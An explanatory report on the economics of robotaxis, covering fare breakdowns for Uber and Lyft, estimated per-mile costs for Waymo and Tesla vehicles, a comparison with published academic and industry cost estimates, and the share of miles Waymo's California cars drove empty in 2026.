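# The economics of robotaxis and their competition with taxis and ride-hailing

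## How taxis and ride-hailing make money, and what removing the driver changes

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on request without a human driver. Software drives it using cameras and other sensors, and riders order it on a phone, much as they would order an Uber. Robotaxis compete with the older taxi and ride-hailing businesses, which need a driver for every ride. The economics of robotaxis is mostly about how removing the driver changes the cost of a ride, and who takes on the driver's work and expenses.

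### Taxi fleets and driver platforms

A taxi fleet makes its money by renting out cars. In the usual arrangement the fleet owns the car and the licence that the city requires, and a driver leases both for a shift or a week at a fixed price. The driver buys the fuel and keeps the fares. The fleet pays for the car, the repairs and the insurance, and it collects the same rent on a dead Tuesday as on New Year's Eve, so a slow day is the driver's problem. (Some fleets split the fares instead, and some taxis belong to the people who drive them.)

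A driver platform is a company such as Uber or Lyft that matches riders with independent drivers. The platform owns almost no cars. Drivers buy, fuel and clean their own cars and choose when to work. Many work part-time. In a report on Philadelphia, Lyft (2025) said that 78 percent of its drivers drive fewer than 20 hours a week and 67 percent also work on other apps. The platform sets the fare, collects it and keeps a share, called the platform fee rate. Gross bookings are the total that riders pay, before the company pays drivers and other costs.

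Uber keeps only a small share of its gross bookings as profit. *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, lists $59.8 billion of gross bookings on 4.1 billion trips, including food deliveries, for the third quarter of 2026. Uber booked $14.8 billion of that as revenue and had $1.4 billion left as operating income, about 34 cents a trip. Rides are more profitable than deliveries, but a rival could not undercut Uber by much just by giving up its own profit.

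A lease and a percentage fee split the risk differently, and drivers care about the difference. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) describe an experiment that offered Uber drivers a virtual taxi lease, in which they paid a fixed weekly sum and kept the fee Uber would normally take. A driver earns more with the lease once weekly fares exceed L ÷ t, where L is the lease payment and t is Uber's fee rate. One offer listed a break-even of $508 in weekly fares, which would mean a lease of $127 if the fee were 25 percent. About 45 percent of the drivers offered the lease took it, and 85 percent of those came out ahead. Many others turned it down even though they would have gained, probably because people dislike owing a fixed amount when their income is uncertain.

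A taxi fleet passes the risk of weak demand to the driver through the lease, and a ride-hailing platform leaves the driver to bear the costs of the car and of waiting for passengers. A robotaxi operator has no driver to take on that risk or those costs, so it depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a car's available time spent carrying passengers.

Ride-hailing has beaten taxis, at least in the United States. Jonathan Hall, an economist at the University of Alabama, notes in his research review *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026) that ride-hailing made up 0.4 percent of all trips Americans took in 2022, nearly eight times the share of taxis and limousines. He attributes this to rides that are cheaper, quicker to arrive and more reliable. In most American cities, the fare a robotaxi has to beat is therefore Uber's or Lyft's.

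### Where the fare goes

Uber and Lyft do not publish a breakdown of the average fare, so the figures here come from two reports by Gridwise, a company that collects trip records from drivers through an app. *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* reports that the average Uber ride cost $24.62 in the second quarter of 2026, of which Uber's fee averaged $5.30. The median Uber ride was cheaper, at $18.01, and Lyft's average was $19.83, with a fee of $3.11. In *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026), Gridwise estimates that insurance took 21 percent of what riders paid, based on data up to the first quarter.

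Government charges vary too much from place to place for a good national figure, so the table takes them from a test in Portland, Oregon, in Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*. Volunteers bought rides in spring 2026 and compared their receipts with the drivers'. On six rides with one driver, city and airport fees came to $16.66, or $2.78 a ride. The driver's pay is whatever is left.

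| Part of an average Uber fare, mid-2026 | Dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's gross pay | 11.37 | 46% |
| Uber's platform fee | 5.30 | 22% |
| Commercial insurance | 5.17 | 21% |
| City and airport fees | 2.78 | 11% |
| Total | 24.62 | 100% |

The table calculates the driver's share as the remainder after the other items, so it needs checking. On the six Portland rides, the driver received $66.73, Uber kept $58.41 including insurance, and the rest went to the city and the airport. The driver's share was therefore 47 percent, very close to the table's figure, but the sample is small and Portland has its own fees and minimum pay rules. Gridwise's average for driver pay is higher, at $15.78 a trip, or 64 percent of the Uber price. However, that average covers ride-hailing drivers in general, and adding it to Uber's fee and the insurance gives more than the fare. The driver's share seems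 to be between just under half and a little over three fifths of the fare, and it is the largest item at either end of that range.

Ride-hailing companies and their critics have long disagreed about how much of each fare the platform keeps. The National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, estimated in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025) that both companies take around 40 percent on average and sometimes 65 or 70 percent of a single fare. Consumer Reports found 43 to 49.5 percent. Uber puts its rate at "around 20%", and Lyft puts its own well under 30 percent. Most of the gap comes from insurance. The table gives Uber 22 percent if insurance is left out, which is near the company's figure, and 43 percent if insurance is counted as money the platform keeps, which is near the critics' figures.

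It is harder to say how much of the insurance line reflects the actual cost of insurance. Uber owns an insurer, Aleka, and Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) quotes the company's own description of the charge as "not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs". After California lowered the cover that ride-hailing companies must carry, insurance costs per ride in the western states fell by 20.6 percent in a year, but riders did not get the savings. *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* (Ismail, 2026), which uses Gridwise's data, reports that prices in the region rose 3.4 percent over the same year and platform fees rose 29.1 percent. Uber has disputed other Gridwise findings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but they suggest that savings from robotaxis may not go straight to passengers either.

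### Which costs leave with the driver

The driver's half of the fare has to cover the car and the benefits an employer would otherwise provide, as well as wages. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented think tank in Washington, has criticised studies of Uber pay for ignoring these expenses. Removing the driver saves the part that pays for a person's time, but the operator still has to pay for the car.

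The main saving from removing the driver is the driver's time, including time between trips. Gridwise puts drivers' gross pay at $24.41 per working hour. At $15.78 a trip, that is about one and a half trips an hour. Drivers spend the rest of the hour waiting or driving to pick up passengers, and in most places the platform pays nothing extra for that time.

Without a driver, the fleet owner has to provide the car, which is more expensive because of its sensors and computers. The owner also pays for fuel, or electricity in Waymo's case. Cleaning hardly appears as a cost under the platform model because drivers clean their own cars unpaid, but a fleet has to hire cleaners and find somewhere for them to work. In Nashville, where Lyft looks after cars for Waymo, Lyft planned to open an 80,000-square-foot depot in October (Lyft, 2026).

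Insurance also remains a cost. At present the driver's personal policy covers the car while it waits for a request, and the platform's commercial policy covers the ride. A robotaxi operator has to insure the car during both periods, though its premium could fall if the software crashes less often than people do.

Drivers also use their judgement to handle situations such as a fire engine blocking the street or a rider leaving a door open. Robotaxi companies replace part of this judgement with remote assistance, so they still pay wages to staff who advise a car from a distance when its software can't determine what to do.

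Put roughly, the saving per ride is

saving = D − v − n

where D is the driver's gross pay, v is the part of D that already went on the car, fuel, cleaning and personal insurance, and n is the new cost of sensors, depots and remote staff. Suppose a third of the $11.37 in the table went on running the car. That leaves about $7.60 of actual pay for time, or 31 percent of the fare, and n has to fit inside it before anyone gains. It is a decent prize, though a lot smaller than the "half the fare" that the table might suggest.

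Companies often report contribution margin, which is revenue from rides minus the costs that rise with each ride or each car, before research and central overheads. An operator can have a positive contribution margin and still lose a great deal of money, because developing the software costs billions regardless of how many rides it provides.

### The argument for robotaxis, and what could defeat it

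The driver is the largest cost of a ride, so a driverless ride could cost less to provide, and its operator could charge less than taxis and ride-hailing services that use drivers.

Cheaper rides would bring in passengers through substitution and market expansion. Only substitution, in which a robotaxi ride replaces one in a taxi or with a human ride-hailing driver, takes business away from those drivers. Market expansion means rides that people would not otherwise have taken by taxi or ride-hailing, such as trips they would have made by bus or in their own car, or not at all.

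Three things could defeat the argument: cars that cost too much, too many empty miles, and driving that isn't reliable enough.

An expensive car can be worth its cost if it is used heavily. A robotaxi could in principle operate for most of the 168 hours in a week, while most of Lyft's Philadelphia drivers work fewer than 20. But many people want rides at the same times, so a fleet large enough for Friday evening has many cars parked on Wednesday morning, and the owner still pays for them. A ride-hailing platform pays almost nothing for its spare drivers, because they have gone home.

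A vehicle-mile is any mile the car drives, an occupied mile is one driven with a passenger, and the empty share is the fraction of vehicle-miles driven without a passenger. Riders pay only for occupied miles, so if half the miles are empty, the fare for each occupied mile has to cover the cost of driving two. State data for the third quarter of 2026 show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Human drivers also drive many empty miles, but they pay for those miles themselves.

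A robotaxi saves the driver's wage only if it can complete its trips without an employee in the front seat. If the software can handle 99 streets in 100 but the company needs an employee in the car for the hundredth, the company still pays a wage, in addition to the cost of an expensive car. Operators therefore limit the operating area, the streets and conditions in which they offer the service, to places where the car can drive alone. A smaller area means fewer possible trips, and a rider who wants to go beyond it will use Uber instead.

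### Who runs robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gives 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. The fleet is unevenly distributed. The figures below come from a Bloomberg tally of September 2026, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

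| Area | Waymo cars | Operating area, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando, Houston | over 50 each | 60 and 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50 to just over 60 each |

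More than half of the cars are in California. Waymo completed a company record of 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard. Lyft, the smaller of the two big platforms, gave 262 million rides in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 million a week, so Waymo gives under 2 percent as many rides in California as Lyft does in total. In Austin and Atlanta, riders order Waymo's cars through Uber, one of its competitors.

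Other American services are smaller. Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started running some cars without one in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and offered free rides at first.

China is the other big market. Baidu, the search engine company, runs a service called Apollo Go and reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Hall gives a similar figure for Waymo across its four cities in May 2025. By the end of October, two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were also selling driverless rides in Beijing and Guangzhou.

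In November 2025, Uber listed Abu Dhabi and Riyadh alongside Atlanta and Austin as places where it had launched autonomous vehicles, according to The Fly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. Companies also use "autonomous" for cars with a paid safety operator on board, so a launch does not necessarily remove the cost of a driver.

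## What a driverless mile costs

A robotaxi operator has to pay for every mile its cars drive. The cost of each vehicle-mile is:

cost per vehicle-mile = (P − R) ÷ M + financing + energy + maintenance + cleaning + depots and parking + insurance + connectivity + remote assistance

P is the price of the car with its sensors and computers, R is its resale value, and M is the number of miles it drives before resale. The other items are also in dollars per mile. Total spending on energy, tyres and repairs rises with distance. Interest, insurance, parking space and remote staff cost about the same per day whether a car drives 50 miles or 250, so a busy car costs much less per mile. The formula leaves out software research, the head office and profit.

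### How far a car drives

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state filings, or about 362,000 miles a day. Bloomberg counted about 2,100 Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles that September, which works out to about 170 miles per car per day, or 62,000 a year. The true average could be lower, because Waymo also had dozens of cars in San Diego, or higher, because it probably had fewer than 2,100 cars in July.

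The state's September ride count works out to about 24 rides per car per day, or one ride for every seven vehicle-miles. *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?*, a technology writer's analysis on om.co based on late-2025 data, gives a similar figure of 25 a day.

The car's working life is harder to estimate. The example assumes four years, or 248,000 miles, and no resale value, because few people want a taxi with that many miles on it. Each $10,000 of resale value would take 4 cents off the cost of a mile. Becker, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs*, used 300,000 kilometres, or 186,000 miles, as the working life of a commercial car. At Waymo's pace, a car would reach that in three years.

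### What the car costs

Waymo's older car, the electric Jaguar I-Pace SUV, costs roughly $175,000, according to om.co, which credits the figure to Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. The vehicle accounts for about $75,000 of that, and the sensors and computer for the other $100,000.

The newer Ojai is a van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, with Waymo's sixth-generation driving system. Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) put the number in service at around 300 and described the van as more cost-effective, but gave no price. An earlier guess on om.co was "maybe $75,000" for the complete vehicle. The example uses that figure because there is no better one, and it could be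 far off.

Tesla relies on cameras and leaves out lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo uses to measure distance. Its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, went on sale to selected customers in November 2026 for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software, according to Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. Buyers can use it only in parts of Texas and Florida where Tesla already runs robotaxis, and deliveries begin in December, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. The retail price may differ from what Tesla spends to build the car.

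Most of what Tesla has learned about running robotaxis comes from the Model Y, not the Cybercab. In July 2026 the driverless Teslas carrying passengers in Austin, Miami, Orlando and Tampa were Model Ys (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Tesla told investors that it expects the Cybercab to replace them and become the largest part of the fleet (Axios, *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up*, 2026).

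Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether the extra sensors are necessary. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that a mix of sensor types is indispensable and that cameras alone aren't enough. On the Jaguar, the $100,000 of sensors and computing comes to 40 cents a mile when spread over 248,000 miles.

People in the industry used to expect these prices to fall faster. *Fully autonomous cars will cost hundreds of thousands* (Axios, 2017) put the best lidar units at $75,000 to $85,000. A U.S. Department of Transportation page lists a self-driving kit at $70,000 to $100,000 in 2014 and a forecast of as little as $7,000 by 2025. The self-driving equipment on Waymo's Jaguar still costs as much as a kit did in 2014. If the guess for the Ojai is right, the whole van costs less than the Jaguar's electronics.

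### The other costs

**Financing.** An operator that pays off a car evenly over its life owes half the price on average. At 8 percent, interest on the Jaguar averages $7,000 a year, or 11 cents a mile. An operator with rich owners may not borrow, but it gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

**Energy.** The price of electricity depends heavily on where and when the cars charge. The example uses 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, from *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026), a study of air taxis for Los Angeles airport trips. The sensors and computer also draw power all day. The example assumes that Waymo's two cars each use 0.45 kilowatt-hours a mile, which costs 13 cents, and that the small Cybercab uses 0.25, which costs 7 cents.

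**Maintenance.** Electric cars need fewer repairs but wear out tyres faster. Becker and colleagues' inputs for Austin come to about 9 cents a mile after their discounts for electric drive and fleet buying. The example rounds this up to 10 cents because the sensors also need maintenance.

**Cleaning.** Becker and colleagues assumed that a robotaxi needs a clean every 40 rides, at $19 a time in San Francisco. For a car giving 24 rides a day, that would be about 7 cents a mile. The example assumes one $20 clean a day, or 12 cents a mile, because the cars return to a depot to charge anyway and passengers leave more mess when no driver is watching.

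**Depots and parking.** A fleet needs chargers, land near its riders, and staff to plug in and move the cars. In San Francisco, the parking and overhead figures from Becker and colleagues add up to about $26 a day per car at 2016 prices. The example uses $34 a day, or 20 cents a mile, to allow for inflation. A small fleet would pay more per car because it still needs a whole depot.

Estimates of insurance costs vary widely. Becker and colleagues started from $1,645 a year for a private car in San Francisco, then cut it by half for safer driving and by another fifth for fleet buying. Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at MIT, used $9,600 a year, according to *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* (Niedermeyer, 2019). The example uses the higher figure, which is 15 cents a mile.

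**Connectivity.** A car needs a constant mobile data link. At an assumed $100 a month, that is 2 cents a mile.

Nunes and Hernandez put the cost of remote assistance at $211,662 a year. That is $24 for every hour of the year, roughly the wages for one desk staffed day and night. With one desk for every 40 cars, remote assistance costs 9 cents a mile. How many cars one desk can serve depends on how often the software needs help.

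| Cost per vehicle-mile | Jaguar, $175,000 | Ojai, $75,000 (a guess) | Tesla Cybercab, $29,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car price spread over its life | $0.71 | $0.30 | $0.12 |
| Financing | $0.11 | $0.05 | $0.02 |
| Energy | $0.13 | $0.13 | $0.07 |
| Maintenance | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cleaning | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Depots and parking | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Insurance | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
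| Connectivity | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Remote assistance | $0.09 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Total | $1.63 | $1.16 | $0.89 |

Buying and financing the car accounts for half the cost per mile of a Jaguar but less than a sixth of that of a Cybercab. An operator that got its cars for free would still spend 75 to 81 cents a mile on everything else.

The Cybercab column assumes that Tesla needs the same depots, cleaners and remote staff as Waymo and that its cars are equally busy, but Tesla has shown neither. Tesla also aims to let customers put their own cars on its robotaxi network (Li and Zardini, 2026, *To Own or Not to Own?*). These owners would also pay the $299 monthly subscription, which adds 6 cents a mile at this mileage, but those who wanted a car anyway would count part of its cost as personal use.

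### Which assumption matters most

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Jaguar | Ojai | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.63 | $1.16 | $0.89 |
| Car lasts 186,000 miles | $1.87 | $1.26 | $0.93 |
| Car lasts 500,000 miles | $1.27 | $1.01 | $0.83 |
| Car drives 120 miles a day | $1.92 | $1.42 | $1.14 |
| Car drives 250 miles a day | $1.41 | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| One remote desk for every 10 cars | $1.88 | $1.41 | $1.14 |
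| Insurance at Uber's charge per ride | $2.21 | $1.74 | $1.47 |

Estimates vary most for insurance. It takes about $5.17 of an average Uber fare, and at that rate a robotaxi giving 24 rides a day would cost $124 a day to insure, or 73 cents a mile. This is probably too high, since Uber has said the charge isn't tied to the insurance cost of each trip. But an estimate of $9,600 a year could easily be too low for a car that spends 16 hours a day in city traffic.

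After insurance, the price of the car matters most for Waymo today. Replacing the Jaguar with an Ojai at the guessed price saves 47 cents a mile, more than making the Jaguar last twice as long would. For a cheap car, price and working life hardly matter, and daily mileage matters much more. Driving 120 miles a day instead of 170 adds 25 cents a mile to the cost of a Cybercab, six times as much as shortening its life to 186,000 miles.

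The lifetime rows assume that cars wear out by distance. Operators may instead scrap robotaxis that still work because newer ones have better and cheaper sensors. In that case, a year of low mileage also spreads the purchase price over fewer miles, and raises the Jaguar's cost per mile by about twice as much as the table shows.

### What companies and consultants claim

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said many times that the Cybercab will cost 20 cents a mile. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, he describes this as the full cost, including energy, maintenance, cleaning, depreciation and insurance. In the example, those five items come to 56 cents a mile for the Cybercab.

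Getting to 20 cents would take something like a car that lasts 500,000 miles (6 cents), electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (2.5 cents), maintenance at 4 cents, cleaning every third day (4 cents) and insurance at $2,500 a year (4 cents). None of these is absurd, and Tesla could manage one or two fairly soon, but achieving all five at once would be hard with a car that has barely carried a paying passenger. Musk's list also leaves out depots and remote staff, which cost the example car 29 cents a mile.

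Tesla has little experience to back the claim so far. Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis by July 2026, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Waymo's cars in California carry passengers that far in about two weeks.

Outside forecasts vary widely. ARK Invest, an investment firm, expects Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi to cost about 40 cents a mile in 2030 and the Cybercab about half that, according to Teslarati. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* projects that early robotaxis will cost more than ride-hailing with a driver when all costs are included, but that their cost per mile will fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030.

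P3 Group, also a consultancy, estimates in *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer* that early commercial services cost about €2.50 per vehicle-kilometre and a large, mature one €1.40, against €1.40 to €1.50 for a taxi. Even the mature figure, about €2.25 a mile, is well above the Jaguar's $1.63. P3 counts software, which the formula leaves out, and the "technical supervision" of the cars, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a newcomer with a small fleet should not expect costs as low as Waymo's, let alone Musk's.

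### The academic estimates

Researchers began estimating the cost of a robotaxi mile before anyone could ride in one, and the early estimates were very low. In 2013 Lawrence Burns and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that a shared driverless taxi would cost 41 cents a mile, or 15 cents if manufacturers designed vehicles for the purpose, compared with $1.60 for a privately owned car. According to Niedermeyer, they imagined a new system in which small, light electric cars replaced private ones and cities needed fewer vehicles and less parking.

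Becker and colleagues list the estimates that followed. One group expected 20 to 30 cents per passenger-mile at the low end, another 35 cents by 2035, and a third as little as 8 cents with help from advertising. A simulation of Austin by Donna Chen and colleagues produced 42 to 49 cents per occupied mile, but it moved all of the city's travel into robotaxis and included little or no cost for cleaning. Becker and colleagues criticized many of these estimates for leaving out cleaning and maintenance or not making their assumptions clear.

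Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, estimated the cost of a driverless mile by adding up its parts. They took the cost of owning an ordinary car, adjusted each item for electric drive, automation and fleet ownership, added local wages and interest rates, and applied realistic speeds, trip lengths and passenger numbers. For Switzerland this gave 58 cents a mile. Cleaning was a large enough cost that they doubted whether shared fleets would be the cheapest way to use driverless cars. They expected many people to keep a private one, because it costs little to drive once the owner has paid for it.

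Becker's group then used the same method in 17 cities. In San Francisco, the cost of a taxi fell from about $1.50 to 35 cents per passenger-mile, and cleaning was the largest remaining item, at a quarter of the total. The saving depended mostly on wages. The driver accounted for 87 percent of the cost of a taxi in Zurich and 43 percent in Jakarta, so the saving was largest in rich countries' cities.

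Nunes and Hernandez also studied San Francisco and got a much higher number. They started from the accounts of real taxi companies there and added the cost of automation. They estimated that a robotaxi would cost $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for a privately owned car. According to Niedermeyer, they priced the vehicle at just $15,000, which they admitted was "unrealistically low". The high estimate came from a $250,000 taxi medallion (the city's licence to run a cab), insurance, remote staff, and cars that carried passengers only 52 percent of the time.

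Nunes and Hernandez thought carmakers were too optimistic. General Motors had said that ride-hailing cost around $3 a mile and would cost about $1 without the driver, cheap enough for almost everyone to switch, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis*. Nunes and Hernandez replied that taxis sit empty too often for that, and that remote staff would have to earn well below the minimum wage for a robotaxi to match the cost of an older private car. In the published version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), they calculated that matching the cost of a private car would require carrying passengers 100 percent of the time and making a profit of 17 cents a mile instead of 27.

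Nunes, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis*, repeated the exercise with data from one unnamed city. They estimated robotaxi fares of $1.42 to $2.24 a mile, against $3.55 for a conventional taxi and $0.95 for a private car. The robotaxi fares include a profit and again assume that the cars are 52 percent utilised. Without the profit and the unused capacity, the fare fell to 47 cents, close to the optimists' estimates, so much of the disagreement was over how busy the cars would be.

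The fares range from $1.42 to $2.24 a mile because the study assumes that remote oversight will shrink as the technology matures. The six published fares fit the formula $1.34 + $4.50 ÷ n to within a cent, where n runs from 5 to 50 and is apparently the number of cars one person can watch. Oversight would then cost 90 cents a mile with five cars per person and 9 cents with fifty.

In tests assuming mature technology, a 5 percent change in utilisation changed the fare by 6.8 cents. The same percentage change in annual mileage changed it by 3.2 cents, and in vehicle financing by 0.4 cents.

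| Estimate | Place | Driverless taxi, per mile | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2013 | United States | $0.41 shared, $0.15 purpose-built | $1.60, private car |
| Chen and colleagues, 2016 | Austin | $0.42–0.49 | |
| Bösch and colleagues, 2018 | Switzerland | $0.58 | |
| Nunes and Hernandez, 2019 version | San Francisco | $1.58–6.01 | $0.72, private car |
| Becker and colleagues, 2020 | San Francisco | $0.35 per passenger | $1.50, taxi |
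| Nunes and colleagues, 2021 | One unnamed city | $1.42–2.24 | $3.55, taxi; $0.95, private car |

None of these researchers had a working robotaxi fleet to measure, and both groups greatly underestimated the price of the car. Becker and colleagues assumed a $25,000 car with $5,000 of sensors and computers, less a 30 percent fleet discount, and took the sensor price from a parts maker's forecast. Nunes and Hernandez assumed $15,000. Waymo's Jaguar costs about eight to twelve times those figures. Because the assumed prices were so low, car finance had little effect in the 2021 tests, whereas a 5 percent change in the price of the Jaguar changes its cost by 4 cents a vehicle-mile.

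The sceptics were also wrong about the medallion. Waymo carries passengers in California under state permits, so it does not need the $250,000 licence that added so much to their estimate. They were closer on the costs that the optimists had left out, especially insurance, remote staff and idle time. A Cybercab at its list price would cost roughly what Becker and colleagues assumed for a vehicle, although they used prices from ten years earlier. Even with a vehicle at that price, the example car costs 89 cents per vehicle-mile, before any allowance for driving empty.

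### A human driver's mile

One benchmark for the cost of a driver's own car is the American tax authority's standard rate for business driving, which was 67 cents a mile in 2024. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on running robotaxi fleets, cites this rate. A new car costs more, about 82 cents a mile, according to *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026). Many ride-hailing drivers use older cars and spend less. Either way, the driver's car costs much less per mile than a Jaguar robotaxi, and less than the Ojai.

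The driver's cost per mile depends on speed, and in slow traffic it exceeds the car's. The transit paper divides an hourly wage of $16.67 by 12 miles an hour to get $1.39 a mile. Adding the cost of the new car brings the total to $2.21, which the paper rounds up to $3 to cover the operator's margin and regulatory costs.

Pay records give a similar range. The $24.41 that Gridwise's drivers gross per working hour covers their time and their car. At one and a half trips an hour, the platform's commercial insurance adds about $8 an hour.

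| Average speed over the working hour | 12 mph | 15 mph | 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's gross pay per vehicle-mile | $2.03 | $1.63 | $1.22 |
| Commercial insurance | $0.67 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
| Total | $2.70 | $2.16 | $1.62 |

At 15 miles an hour, a mile with a human driver costs $2.16 and a mile in a driverless Jaguar costs $1.63, which is 53 cents less. If the Jaguar is insured at Uber's rate, its mile costs $2.21, 5 cents more than the human driver's. The Ojai saves between 42 cents and $1.00 a mile, depending on insurance, but only if the guess about its price is right.

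Robotaxis compete best with human drivers in slow, crowded cities, where a driver covers few miles in an hour. Waymo's California cars work in these conditions. If they run about 16 hours a day, as om.co estimates, their 170 miles a day average under 11 miles an hour, including waiting. At that pace, a human driver would cost more than the $2.70 a mile in the first column, and even a Jaguar with expensive insurance would be cheaper. On faster suburban roads, the cost of a human-driven mile falls to $1.62, within a cent of the Jaguar's, although a robotaxi there would also drive more miles a day, which would lower its fixed cost per mile.

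These are costs per vehicle-mile, and fares also have to cover the miles driven without passengers. *Like Uber or Like Buses?* reports that Uber's fares on six Los Angeles airport routes ranged from $1.92 to $3.90 a mile.

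## Empty miles, idle hours and the price of a passenger mile

Suppose a robotaxi drives V miles at a cost of c dollars each, and a share e of them are empty. The operator spends c × V and sells (1 − e) × V occupied miles, so

cost per occupied mile = cost per vehicle-mile ÷ (1 − empty share)

Each extra percentage point of empty driving raises the cost of an occupied mile by more than the one before. A rise in the empty share of miles from 40 to 50 percent adds a third of the cost of a vehicle-mile to each occupied mile, and a rise from 50 to 60 percent adds half the cost of a vehicle-mile.

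| Empty share | Jaguar, $1.63 per vehicle-mile | Ojai, $1.16 (a guess) | Cybercab, $0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.72 | $1.93 | $1.48 |
| 48% | $3.13 | $2.23 | $1.71 |
| 55% | $3.62 | $2.58 | $1.98 |

The figures for Waymo's California cars are close to those in the middle row. At that level, a Jaguar would lose money charging what Uber charges on some Los Angeles airport routes.

### Waymo's filings in California

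The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services in the state, requires robotaxi companies to report their rides and mileage every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California and drove 33.3 million miles, according to Hubbard. The average ride was 4.25 miles. Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent the previous quarter.

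The cars drove an average of 8.2 miles per ride, which would cost $13.30 in a Jaguar and about $9.50 in an Ojai. Each car averaged about 21 rides a day over the quarter, compared with 24 in September, the busiest month.

The increase in the share of empty miles from 41.1 to 47.9 percent raises the Jaguar's cost per occupied mile by 36 cents, from $2.77 to $3.13. This overstates the effect, because only wear, energy and maintenance costs rise with distance. Counting only those, the extra empty driving added about 21 cents to each occupied mile.

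Hubbard's third-quarter figures come from a compilation of Waymo's filing. His second-quarter figure matches the monthly records that Platform Aeronaut, a data site, reproduces from the CPUC's files. From April to June, Waymo's cars drove 28.1 million miles, of which 11.6 million, or 41.1 percent, were empty. In the same records, the empty share was 51.5 percent in January 2024 and 44.3 percent in September 2025, the same two figures that appear in The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. ("Deadheading" means driving empty.) The lowest months so far were April and May 2026, at 40.7 percent.

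Waymo's reported average party size rose from 1.26 passengers in March 2026 to 1.56 in April, which looks more like a change in how Waymo counts people than in how people travel. In 2022 Waymo also had to correct some mileage reports because they included cars that were being tested or were open only to employees, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

### Why the empty share rose

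Hubbard offers three explanations, and more than one could be true.

Weak summer demand alone could explain the whole increase in the share of miles Waymo's cars drove empty. Waymo kept adding cars while rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, before rising to 357,000 in September. If the fleet drove the same total distance each month and the average ride length didn't change, the empty share would have been about 51 percent in July and August and 41 percent in September. September's true share was probably higher, because the fleet was growing and so probably drove more than in July.

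**Preparing new territory.** On August 14 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California and its use of the Ojai vehicle (Huneycutt, 2026). Waymo's filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Some cars may have been driving in areas where nobody could order them yet.

Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and gradually returned to them from the end of July. Hubbard suggests that the cars may have been poorly distributed while only part of the network was open. A repeat is likely, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from state freeways in November (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

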